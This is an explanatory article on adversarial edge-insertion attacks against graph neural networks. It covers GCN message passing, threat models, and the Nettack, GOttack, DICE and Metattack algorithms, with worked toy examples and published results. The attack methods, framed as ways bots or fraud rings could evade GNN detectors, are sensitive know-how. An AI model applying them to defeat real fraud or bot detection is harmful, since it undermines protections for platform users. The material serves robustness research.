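# Adversarial edge insertion against graph neural networks, and defences that down-weight uncertain or suspicious edges

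## How message passing works and what an inserted edge does to it

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data made up of nodes, such as papers or user accounts, joined by edges, such as citations or follows. To classify a node, a GNN combines the node's own features with those of the nodes linked to it. This improves accuracy considerably where linked nodes tend to belong to the same class. But because the prediction depends on linked nodes, an attacker who can create edges can change a node's predicted label by linking it to a few nodes of another class, without touching the node's own data. Researchers have studied this attack, called adversarial edge insertion, since about 2018 and have proposed dozens of defences. Many of these lower the weight of an edge when the two nodes it joins look too different or when the model's information about one of them is uncertain.

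Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, calls GNNs the default model class for relational data. The survey covers twelve fields, including social networks, recommendation, fraud detection and cybersecurity. In several of these fields, some people have a reason to want the model to give a wrong answer.

### Classifying papers on a citation graph

Most of the research uses Cora, a citation network of 2,708 scientific papers. Each paper is a node, and a citation between two papers is an edge, whose direction most studies ignore. A paper's features are a row of 1,433 zeros and ones showing which words from a fixed vocabulary it contains. Every paper belongs to one of seven subject classes. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) gives the model all the links and word rows but only 140 labelled papers, 20 per class.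 The model must predict the other labels, and it is tested on 1,000 papers.

Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is the standard GNN and the undefended baseline in nearly all work on attacks. One layer of it computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here each row of the table $H^{(l)}$ is one node's representation at layer $l$, and $H^{(0)}$ is the feature table $X$. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge, and a 0 otherwise. $\tilde A = A + I$ adds a link from every node to itself, so a node's own features enter its average. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix of the degrees $\tilde d_i$, the number of links at each node including the one to itself. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights the model learns in training, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function,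 usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

For a single node the same formula reads

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in \tilde N(i)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\,\tilde d_j}}\; h_j^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\Big)$$

where $\tilde N(i)$ is the set of node $i$'s neighbours together with $i$ itself. Each neighbour sends its current representation as a message, and the node adds the messages up. This step is aggregation, and the fraction in front of each message is the edge weight. Kipf and Welling stack two such layers and turn the output into class probabilities, so the prediction for a paper depends on papers up to two links away.

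The edge weight depends only on the degrees of the two nodes, and every defence that re-weights edges starts from this fact. A message from a paper on the same subject gets the same weight as one from an unrelated paper if the two papers have the same number of links.

### Why averaging over neighbours helps

Kipf and Welling also trained a network that uses only each paper's words, with no aggregation step, and it reached 55.1% accuracy on Cora. Label propagation, an older method that ignores the words and spreads the known labels along the links, reached 68.0%. The GCN, which uses both words and links, reached 81.5%. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Li, Han and Wu, 2018) isolates the effect of the averaging more directly by comparing networks that differ only in whether they include the matrix $\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$. Adding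 it raised accuracy on Cora from 53% to 71% with one layer and from 56% to 80% with two.

Their explanation is that the GCN layer smooths features by replacing each node's features with a weighted average over the node and its neighbours. Papers in one cluster cite each other densely, so their averages move towards each other, which makes them easier to classify. A paper that lacks the typical words of its subject gains them from its neighbours. But Li and colleagues proved that repeated averaging drives all the nodes of a connected graph towards representations that no longer separate the classes, which is one reason GCNs usually have only two or three layers.

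Message passing relies on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. Kipf and Welling criticised earlier methods for building this assumption into their training objective, since an edge need not mean similarity. Their own layer still depends on it in practice, because averaging over neighbours summarises a node well only if the neighbours resemble it. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same point about label propagation, whose predictions are reliable to the extent that neighbours share labels.

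The usual measure is edge homophily, the fraction of edges whose two ends have the same label. *ASEHybrid* (2026) writes it as

$$h_{\text{edge}} = \frac{|\{(u,v)\in E : y_u = y_v\}|}{|E|}$$

with $E$ the set of edges and $y_u$ the class of node $u$. For Cora, *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (2022) gives a value of 0.81. Some of that would arise by chance, given the sizes of the classes; a version of the measure that corrects for this still comes to 0.77. On graphs with heterophily, where linked nodes mostly differ in class, a neighbour's label can still be informative, but plain similarity is a poor guide to which edges are useful.

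Cora has 5,278 edges by the 2022 paper's count (counts differ a little between versions of the dataset). Since a fraction of 0.81 join papers of the same class, about a thousand genuine citations join papers of different classes. A cross-class edge is therefore not proof of an attack, and a defence that removed all such edges would also discard these citations.

### What the attacker may do

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, state the attacker's problem in a form that covers most of the literature. The attacker looks for a changed adjacency matrix $A'$ that makes the model's error as large as possible:

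$$\max_{A'}\; \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|A' - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta$$

Here $f$ is the GNN, $\theta^*$ its trained parameters, $y$ the true labels, and $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ a loss that grows as the predictions get worse. The expression $\|A'-A\|_0$ counts the entries in which the two matrices differ. The budget $\Delta$ is the largest number of edges the attacker may add or delete, and it is multiplied by 2 because each undirected edge occupies two entries of the matrix.

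The budget is a proxy for the requirement that an attack go unnoticed. With images, researchers can require that a change be invisible to the eye. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* that graphs have no agreed equivalent, and most authors count changed edges.

The rest of a threat model specifies when the change happens, which nodes it should harm, and what the attacker knows. In an evasion attack, the defender has already trained the model on the clean graph, so $\theta^*$ stays fixed while the attacker changes the edges. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the edges before training, so every candidate $A'$ implies different parameters. This makes poisoning harder to optimise, but it does not make the model safer. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Nettack, which attacks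 one node at a time, with a limit of one edge change per target. Undefended models misclassified 27.8% of the targets under evasion and 32.5% after retraining on the poisoned graph, averaged over three citation datasets and four kinds of GNN.

A targeted attack tries to make the model misclassify one chosen node. Its loss is usually a version of the margin, which is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. The attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. A global attack tries to lower accuracy over the whole test set, so it has to spread one budget over many nodes.

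A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and the data. A grey-box attacker has the data and the training labels but not the model, so the attacker trains a surrogate model, attacks it, and hopes the same edges work on the real one. A black-box attacker has neither parameters nor labels and can at most submit queries. When a model is defended, interpreting the results also depends on whether the attack was adapted to the defence. In a transfer (non-adaptive) attack, the attacker picks edges against an undefended surrogate and then tries them on the defended model. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and picks edges that get past it. Mujkanovic and colleagues stress that any attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, because a model that withstands a weak attack may still fail against a better one.

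Attackers are more likely to insert edges in social networks or fraud networks than in Cora, where nobody is likely to forge citations to move a paper from one subject to another. *RoBCtrl* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how malicious social bots, automated accounts that pose as people, interact with ordinary users to disguise themselves from detectors, the best of which are now GNNs. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) simulates groups of fraudsters who camouflage one another in networks of spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance claims. In both settings, attackers can add links with little effort.

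However, these attackers are weaker than the one in the formula. A bot's operator controls a few accounts, cannot see the whole network and has no access to the detector. The operator can make a bot follow a thousand strangers but cannot make two strangers follow each other, whereas the formula allows a change to any entry of $A$. Results from white-box attacks on Cora therefore show the worst case and are less useful for predicting what a given fraudster will manage.

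### A small example

A toy graph shows the mechanism. Each node belongs to class A or B and contains some of six words. Words 1 to 3 are typical of class A, and words 4 to 6 of class B. A node's score is the number of its A words minus the number of its B words. To classify a node, the model averages the scores of the node and its neighbours, then predicts A if the average is positive and B if it is negative.

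| Node | Words 1–6 | Score | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 110000 | +2 | target, class A |
| a1 | 111000 | +3 | genuine neighbour |
| a2 | 011000 | +2 | genuine neighbour |
| b1 | 000111 | −3 | first inserted neighbour |
| b2 | 000110 | −2 | second inserted neighbour |
| b3 | 000111 | −3 | third inserted neighbour |

This is a GCN with one layer, fixed weights and no nonlinearity. It uses a plain average, which is what a GCN's edge weights produce when all nodes have the same degree. Since the model learns nothing, poisoning and evasion have the same effect.

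The attacker now links t to b1, b2 and b3 in turn.

| Edges at t | Average | Label |
|---|---|---|
| a1, a2 | (2 + 3 + 2) / 3 = 7/3 | A |
| a1, a2, b1 | (7 − 3) / 4 = 1 | A |
| a1, a2, b1, b2 | (4 − 2) / 5 = 0.4 | A |
| a1, a2, b1, b2, b3 | (2 − 3) / 6 = −1/6 | B |

After the third insertion, the model labels t as B, though t has the same words as before and still scores +2 by itself. A classifier that ignored the edges would label t correctly, so one crude defence is to drop every edge. On Cora, by Kipf and Welling's figures, that would lower accuracy from 81.5% to 55.1%. The defences in the literature try to keep most of the accuracy gained from edges while reducing the influence of b1, b2 and b3.

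Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, define a node's robustness as the smallest number of edge changes that makes the model misclassify it. For t that number is three. Two insertions fail even if both new neighbours score −3, because the average is still 1/5. Deletion alone can never flip t. Removing a1 lowers the sum of the scores by 3, as much as inserting b1 does, but t has only two edges, and removing both leaves t's own score of +2 as the average.

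The imbalance is far greater on Cora, where an attacker could delete about four links from an average paper or add a link to any of some 2,700 others. In the appendix to *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, the strongest attacks on every model tested consisted mostly of insertions. But this pattern depends on the task. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018) found deletions more damaging on Cora when the goal was to disrupt the prediction of missing links.

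The toy graph is small enough to choose which nodes to attach by inspection. On Cora, there are more than three billion ways to choose three new neighbours for a single paper, so the attacks need algorithms to select them.

### Why nodes with few links are easier to flip

Let t have $d$ genuine neighbours, and let $S$ be the sum of their scores and its own. After $m$ insertions of nodes that score −3, the average is

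$$\frac{S - 3m}{d + 1 + m}$$

The label flips once $3m$ exceeds $S$. Each genuine neighbour of the right class adds 2 or 3 to $S$, which raises the threshold for $m$ by 2/3 of an edge or one edge. In the next table, t has equal numbers of neighbours like a1 and neighbours like a2.

| Genuine neighbours | Sum S | Average after one insertion | Insertions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 1 |
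| 2 | 7 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 27 | 2.0 | 10 |

Experiments on real graphs also show that nodes with few links are easier to misclassify. The 2018 study of node embeddings found this when it attacked every node in Cora in turn, even though it set the budget at three more than the target's number of links, which gave well-connected nodes a larger one. Ngo and colleagues ran seven attacks on four undefended GNNs and found misclassification rates of only 0.05 to 0.28 for the nodes with the most links. They argue that earlier evaluations made GNNs look more fragile than they are because they seldom targeted such nodes.

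The inserted neighbour's degree also affects the GCN's edge weight. Suppose t has two genuine links and gains a third, so that $\tilde d_t = 4$. If the new neighbour has one other link, its message arrives with weight $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 3} \approx 0.29$. If it is a much-cited paper with 99 other links, the weight is $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 101} \approx 0.05$. *Structack* (2021) concludes more generally that degree normalisation, which keeps hubs from dominating their neighbours, leaves GNNs more exposed to attacks from low-degree nodes. These include newly made accounts with hardly any links.

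How much protection a high degree gives also depends on how the experimenter sets the budget. With a fixed budget of three edges, the attack succeeds against the toy target with two neighbours and fails against the one with ten. Mujkanovic and colleagues, in their main comparison of targeted attacks, allow as many changes as the target has links. Under that rule the toy results reverse, and two insertions fail against the node with two neighbours while ten succeed against the node with ten. This happens because t's own score of +2 stays fixed, so it counts for less as the numbers of original and inserted edges grow.

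## Nettack: choosing edges to misclassify one node

Nettack selects edges by greedy search. It tries every permitted change to the graph, keeps the one that brings the target closest to misclassification, and repeats from the changed graph until the budget runs out. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) presented it in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* as one of the first attacks on GNNs, and later studies still use it as a baseline. Its standard form is a grey-box poisoning attack on a single target; lowering accuracy across a whole graph needs a different objective.

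### A surrogate without the nonlinearity

To find the best edge exactly, an attacker would have to retrain the GCN for every candidate. Zügner and colleagues instead train one simplified model on the clean graph and keep its weights fixed. They remove the nonlinearity between the two GCN layers, so the two weight matrices merge into a single matrix $W$:

$$Z' = \text{softmax}\big(\hat A^2 X W\big), \qquad \hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$$

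The matrix $\hat A^2$ holds the weight with which each node's features reach every other node within two steps. The softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, shifts the log-probabilities of all classes by the same amount. It therefore has no effect on the difference between two classes, and the attacker can drop it. For a target $v_0$ of class $c_{\text{old}}$, the attacker's loss is

$$L_s(A; v_0) = \max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}} \big[\hat A^2 X W\big]_{v_0 c} - \big[\hat A^2 X W\big]_{v_0 c_{\text{old}}}$$

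This is the margin with its sign reversed, so the surrogate misclassifies the target when it rises above zero.

The score of a candidate edge is $L_s$ after the attacker adds that edge, or removes it if it already exists. Since $XW$ does not depend on the edges, the attacker computes it once. Only the target's row of $\hat A^2$ matters, and a formula in the paper updates each entry of that row in constant time, so the attacker can practically compute the exact effect of thousands of candidates. A gradient would give only the slope of the loss for a very small change in an edge, whereas an edge is either present or absent. In some cases that Zügner and colleagues plot, the gradient has the wrong sign.

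### The greedy loop

With the surrogate trained, Nettack repeats four steps:

1. List the edge changes that the threat model permits.
2. Compute the score of each.
3. Do the same for changes to single features, such as adding a word to a paper.
4. Make the change with the highest score and update the graph.

In the toy graph from the previous section, the margin is the average score at t, so the loop selects the change that lowers this average most. The table leaves out feature changes and shows the chosen edge in bold.

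| Change | Step 1 (average 7/3) | Step 2 (average 1) | Step 3 (average 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link t to b1 | **1.00** | – | – |
| Link t to b3 | 1.00 | **0.20** | – |
| Link t to b2 | 1.25 | 0.40 | −0.17 |
| Remove the link to a1 | 2.00 | 0.33 | **−0.50** |
| Remove the link to a2 | 2.50 | 0.67 | −0.25 |

Nettack adds two edges and then deletes one. Removing a1 and adding a node that scores −3 both lower the sum by 3, but adding a node also increases the number of nodes in the average. This larger divisor helps the attacker while the sum stays positive, but once the sum turns negative it makes the average less negative, so deletion works better. Either kind of change would flip the label at step 3. The loop does not look ahead, so it may not always find the smallest successful set of changes, although it does here.

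Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target from the attacker nodes, whose edges and features the attacker can change. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node, and every new edge connects to it. In an influencer attack, the attacker controls other nodes, such as hijacked accounts already linked to the target, and does not manipulate the target directly.

The two-layer surrogate shows why the indirect route is weaker. If t gains a neighbour u and the two share no other neighbours, u's features reach t with weight

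$$[\hat A^2]_{tu} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_t \tilde d_u}}\left(\frac{1}{\tilde d_t} + \frac{1}{\tilde d_u}\right)$$

With $\tilde d_t = 4$ and $\tilde d_u = 3$, this is about 0.17. If the attacker links u to a1 instead, then $\tilde d_{a1} = 4$, $\tilde d_t$ stays at 3, and u's features reach t only through a1, with weight 1/12, or about 0.08.

### The 2018 experiment

Zügner and colleagues attacked three networks: Cora-ML, a version of the Cora citation network with 2,810 papers; Citeseer, another citation network; and Polblogs, a network of political blogs. They gave the surrogate 20% of the labels, half for training and half for deciding when to stop training. In each of five random splits, they chose 40 targets that the surrogate classified correctly: the 10 with the highest margin, the 10 with the lowest and 20 at random. The budget for each target was its number of links plus two.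 The next table shows the share of targets that a GCN still classified correctly after training on the changed graph.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Random links to other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Gradient-based direct attack | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Nettack through five neighbours | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

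The random attack also spent its whole budget on cross-class edges, yet most targets on the citation networks were still classified correctly, so success depends heavily on which node of another class the attacker picks. Nettack's changes also worked on models that differ considerably from the surrogate. On Cora-ML, they reduced the accuracy on the targets of DeepWalk, which learns node representations from the links alone, from 0.82 to 0.02. Direct attacks still did substantial damage when the attacker could see only the tenth of the graph nearest the target.

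These figures showed that undefended GNNs were fragile, but the test conditions favoured the attacker. If a paper has two links, a budget of four changes is enough to replace both neighbours. The target selection also tends to miss nodes with many links, a bias that Ngo and colleagues criticise.

### Why it adds edges, and why to other classes

Nettack tends to insert edges and to connect nodes of different classes because those changes score well, not because a rule favours them. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) proves that in a homophilous graph, a single change raises the attacker's loss only if it adds a cross-class edge or removes a same-class one, though some cross-class edges do no damage. The proof assumes a two-layer linear GNN, features that consist of the class plus uniform noise, and the same proportion of same-class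 neighbours at every node. Under the same assumptions, changes at the target do more harm than changes further away.

They then ran Nettack with a budget of one change per target. On Cora, 99.3% of 150 effective attacks were insertions, and on Pubmed and Citeseer all of them were. Every insertion on these three homophilous networks joined nodes of different classes. On FB100, a social network in which linked nodes share a class only about half the time, 50% of the attacks linked the target to a node whose true class differed from the target's. But in every case, the class that a GCN predicted for the new neighbour differed from the target's. The score depends on the features and the surrogate's weights, so a misclassified node of the target's own class works equally well for the attacker.

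Nettack also tends to choose new neighbours with few links. On FB100 and a patent network, Zhu and colleagues found that almost all the new neighbours had only one or two. The two-layer surrogate magnifies the effect of degree normalisation that *Structack* describes. In a single layer, a neighbour with one other link has about six times the weight of a neighbour with 99 others. Over two layers, the formula for $[\hat A^2]_{tu}$ gives weights of 0.17 and 0.013, a ratio of 13.

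### Two tests of unnoticeability

Zügner and colleagues thought a budget alone would not keep an attack hidden, so Nettack rejects changes that fail either of two tests. The first is a statistical test of the degree distribution, meaning how many nodes have one link, two links and so on. In many real networks it roughly follows a power law, $p(d) \propto d^{-\alpha}$. The test compares the hypothesis that the degrees before and after the attack come from one power law ($H_0$) with the hypothesis that they come from two ($H_1$):

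$$\Lambda = -2\,l(H_0) + 2\,l(H_1) < 0.004$$

Here $l$ is the log-likelihood. The conference version of the paper printed it with a sign error, which Zügner and colleagues later corrected. The threshold is so strict that an investigator who used it would raise a false alarm for 95% of pairs of samples that came from the same power law.

The second test is a fixed rule about words. Nettack may add word $i$ to paper $u$ only if that word often appears alongside words the paper already contains:

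$$p(i \mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j} > \sigma$$

$S_u$ is the set of words in the paper, $E_{ij}$ is 1 if some paper contains both $i$ and $j$, and $d_j$ is the number of words that occur with $j$ anywhere in the dataset. The threshold $\sigma$ is half the largest value the expression can take. Without this test, Nettack often added "david" to papers on neural networks, though no paper in that class contained the word. With the test, it added words such as "probability" and "bayesian", which occur in that class but suggest another one.

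The tests barely weakened the attack, partly because they constrain so little. The degree test counts each node's links but ignores which nodes they join. If b1 has a link to some node x, an attacker could replace the links t–a1 and b1–x with t–b1 and a1–x. Every node would keep its degree, so $\Lambda$ would not change. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, point out that repeated swaps like this can rewire an entire graph. Neither test compares the features of the two nodes that a new edge joins, and similarity-based defences exploit this gap.

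### Whether the node still belongs to its old class

An adversarial example is supposed to change the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. In a graph, adding enough edges might change the correct answer too. If an account that followed two gardeners now also follows twenty spammers, "spammer" may be the right prediction.

Gosch and colleagues measured how often this happens by generating graphs whose statistics they knew exactly. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes share an edge with probability 0.63% if they are in the same class and 0.15% otherwise. These probabilities match the numbers of same-class and cross-class links at a typical Cora node. Each node has 21 random features, whose means differ between the classes. The parameter $K$ is the distance between the means in standard deviations, so a higher $K$ makes the features more informative.

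The generating process is known, so the best possible classifier is known too. This is the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable class given the features, the links and the other nodes' labels. Gosch and colleagues use it as the reference. Suppose the GNN and the reference agree on a node before the graph is changed. The changed graph is adversarial if only the GNN's prediction changes. If only the reference's prediction changes, the GNN is over-robust at that node.

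The next table shows how often the reference changed its answer when the attacker linked a node to others of the opposite class.

| | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy from features alone | 68.4% | 83.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Best accuracy with links | 91.7% | 94.7% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| Answer changed, 1 edge added | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Answer changed, 3 edges added | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
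| Answer changed, as many edges as the node had | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Answer changed, two more than that | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The last row uses Nettack's 2018 budget. A short calculation explains the high figures. Each link to a class B node multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 0.63/0.15, or 4.2, and each link to a class A node divides them by the same factor. A node with two neighbours in A and three in B, like t after the three insertions, therefore has odds of 4.2 to 1 in favour of B from its links. At $K = 1$, a typical node's features favour its true class by only about 1.6 to 1, which is too weak to offset the links.

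All the GNNs in the study were over-robust wherever links mattered for accuracy. One attack linked the target to opposite-class nodes with features as close as possible to its own. Under this attack, at $K = 0.5$ and with a budget equal to the target's degree, 30.3% of the GCN's measured robustness lay beyond the point at which the reference changed its prediction. The share was 11.4% when Nettack chose the edges. Adding label propagation to the GCN's predictions reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy.

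The Bayes classifier is unknown for real datasets, but Gosch and colleagues found a similar pattern on Cora-ML. They linked each paper to papers from a single wrong class that used similar words to its own. Half the papers with one genuine link kept their predicted label after more than ten such links were added. This is compatible with Nettack's near-perfect success because a GCN averages features, not labels. In the toy graph, a class B node that contained t's own words would score +2, and any number of links to such nodes would leave t in class A.

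How far the objection undermines the attack literature depends on who made the links. The Bayes classifier assumes that the normal process produced every edge. A forged citation does not change what a paper is about, so on Cora the original label stays correct however many links an attacker adds, and a defence that preserves it is working as intended. But the original label can become wrong if the node itself changes. Gosch and colleagues give the example of a social media account that an attacker has taken over and uses for malicious activity while trying to stay undetected. A classifier that still labels the account genuine is wrong, and a defence that discounts its new links would make that error more likely. Gosch and colleagues' results also suggest that model rankings are reliable under strong attacks, because the order stays the same whether or not the measure accounts for changes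 of class, though it can change considerably under weak attacks.

### GOttack: choosing neighbours by their place in the graph

Nettack scores nearly every node as a possible neighbour for the target. Alom, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *GOttack*, noticed that its choices cluster in one structural group and used this to shorten the list of candidates. They describe a node by the positions it occupies in connected subgraphs of up to five nodes. There are 73 such positions, called orbits. Orbit 15 is the end of a chain of five nodes, and orbit 18 is the tip of the long arm of a five-node fork. GOttack counts how often each node occupies each orbit and keeps the nodes for which 15 and 18 are the two most frequent. It then scores only these with Nettack's surrogate loss and picks the best.

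On Cora this group contains 24% of the nodes but received 77% of Nettack's first edges. On Polblogs the figures are 9% and 97.5%. Alom and colleagues' explanation is that nodes at the periphery of the graph are far from the target and so are likely to differ from it in class. Degree probably contributes too, since a node that mostly appears at the end of chains tends to have few links, and nodes with few links carry more weight in a GCN. The pattern is much weaker on Pubmed, where the group has 20% of the nodes and received 25% of the first edges. On BlogCatalog, a network of blogs with low homophily, the group received slightly less than its share.

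Alom and colleagues compared GOttack with Nettack, using one edge per target, on five datasets and three undefended GNNs. GOttack had a higher misclassification rate in 12 of the 15 combinations, though by less than 0.1 percentage points in four of them. The overall rates they report, 52.1% for GOttack and 47.0% for Nettack, are medians; the means are much closer, at 45.9% and 44.8%. A large advantage would be surprising, because both attacks use the same loss and GOttack considers fewer nodes. With a single edge, GOttack can do better only if Nettack's degree test excludes a better edge or if the surrogate ranks the candidates differently from the real model.

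The shorter list saves time on some graphs. GOttack took 48 seconds on Cora, compared with 60 for Nettack, and 512 seconds on BlogCatalog, compared with 917, but it was marginally slower on Pubmed. Its lead in attack accuracy did not hold in the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, which tuned every model in the same way and included more high-degree targets. All four people who wrote the GOttack paper also worked on that benchmark. With one edge per target and after retraining on the changed graph, a GCN misclassified 33.3% of GOttack's targets and 33.5% of Nettack's on Cora, and 34.3% and 36.4% on Citeseer.

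## Metattack and gradient attacks: lowering accuracy across a whole graph

Experimenters usually set a global attack's budget as a percentage of the existing edges. On Cora-ML, which has 2,810 papers, 5% is 399 changes. Nettack's 2018 budget for each target paper was its number of links plus two, which averages nearly eight changes, so 399 changes would cover only about 50 papers. A global attack therefore needs changes that each affect many predictions, or it must find the nodes whose predictions will flip after one or two changes.

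### DICE: a baseline that uses only labels

*Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (Waniek, Michalak and colleagues, 2016) proposed DICE ("disconnect internally, connect externally") to help a group of people hide from community-detection software. Such software looks for groups with many links between members and few to outsiders, so members unfriend one another and befriend outsiders. *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still uses DICE as a baseline for hiding communities.

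In work on node classification, DICE treats each class as a group. For each change, it chooses at random between deleting an edge within a class and adding one between classes. It needs no model, features or gradients, but it does need the true label of every node, including the test nodes. Both kinds of change lower homophily, but they do little damage at small budgets. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) reports that when DICE changed 5% of the edges in Cora-ML, a GCN's error rose only from 16.6% to 18.0%.

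### Metattack: the graph as a hyperparameter

Zügner and Günnemann's own attack, now known as Metattack, is a grey-box poisoning attack. It addresses a problem with two levels:

$$\max_{A'}\; \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A', X)\big)$$

The inner level is the defender's training run on the changed graph, and the outer level is the attacker's choice of that graph. Nettack avoids the inner level by keeping its surrogate's weights fixed. Metattack instead treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training, such as the learning rate. Researchers were already tuning hyperparameters by computing how the loss after training depends on them. Metattack applies the same calculation to the edges and uses the result to make the trained model worse.

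Suppose training consists of $T$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{train}}(\theta_k, A')$$

Every $\theta_k$ depends on the edges, so the full derivative of the attack loss, the meta-gradient, has two parts:

$$\frac{d\,\ell_{\text{attack}}}{dA'} = \frac{\partial\,\ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial A'} + \frac{\partial\,\ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA'}$$

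The left-hand part is an edge's effect on the messages that a trained model averages, which is all that matters in an evasion attack. The right-hand part is the edge's effect on the weights the model learns. To compute the right-hand part, the attacker unrolls the training run, storing the weights at every step and applying the chain rule back to the start.

The toy graph shows how large the effect through the weights can be. Suppose the model now multiplies a node's average by a learned weight $w$ and predicts A if the product is positive. Node t, with average $\bar x$, is the only labelled node. Training starts from $w = 0$ and takes one gradient step of size 0.1 on the squared error $\tfrac12(1 - w\bar x)^2$, which gives $w = 0.1\,\bar x$.

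| Edges at t during training | Average at t | Learned w | Label of an untouched class A node |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2 | 7/3 | 0.23 | A |
| a1, a2, b1 | 1 | 0.10 | A |
| a1, a2, b1, b2, b3 | −1/6 | −0.017 | B |

Three edges at one training node reverse the class the model associates with each word, and it then mislabels every node whose own neighbourhood is intact. A real model is trained on many labelled nodes, so each edge has a smaller effect.

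The attacker lacks the test labels and has to estimate the loss on the test nodes. One variant uses the loss on the labelled nodes. The stronger variant, Meta-Self, trains a surrogate on the clean graph, treats its predictions as the labels of the unlabelled nodes, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Start the surrogate from random weights and train it on the current graph. Zügner and Günnemann used 100 steps and Nettack's linearised two-layer GCN.
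2. Compute the loss on the unlabelled nodes and its meta-gradient $g_{uv}$ for every pair of nodes.
3. Score each pair as $S(u,v) = g_{uv}(1 - 2a_{uv})$, where $a_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge exists and 0 otherwise. This reverses the sign for existing edges, because the only possible change there is a deletion.
4. Flip the pair with the highest score, provided the change passes Nettack's degree test and leaves no node without links.
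5. Repeat from step 1 until the budget runs out.

### The 2019 results

The next table gives the error of a GCN, in per cent, after training on a graph with 5% of its edges changed.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| Gradient that ignores the training run | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| Metattack, loss on labelled nodes | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
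| Metattack, Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |

Meta-Self lowered the GCN's accuracy by 7.9, 6.1 and 16.1 percentage points on the three datasets. On Citeseer, the attacked GCN was less accurate than a classifier that ignored the links. Nettack, run against randomly chosen targets, raised the error on Citeseer to 31.9% but did not finish within three days on the other two datasets.

A further test on Cora-ML confirmed that the damage came mostly through the trained weights. With 25% of the edges changed, a GCN trained on the clean graph still classified more than 80% of nodes correctly on the poisoned graph. A GCN trained on the poisoned graph classified only about half correctly, even on the clean graph.

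About 81% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were insertions, and 71% were insertions between classes. DICE makes the same kind of changes, so Zügner and Günnemann concluded that linking different classes could not by itself explain the damage. They also compared the inserted edges with ordinary ones by path length, centrality and degree, but found no clear distinction and left the question open.

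Metattack is computationally demanding because it calculates a gradient for every pair of nodes and repeats the training run for every flip. Zügner and Günnemann put its limit at roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card.

### The projected gradient attack: fractions of an edge

A greedy attack never reconsiders a flip, even after later flips have changed the graph. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) adjust all candidate flips together. They give every pair of nodes a number $s$ between 0 (leave the pair alone) and 1 (flip it). Fractional values have no meaning in the real graph, but the GCN formula accepts them. In the toy graph with fixed weights, half a link to b1 would lower t's average from 7/3 to 5.5/3.5, or about 1.57.

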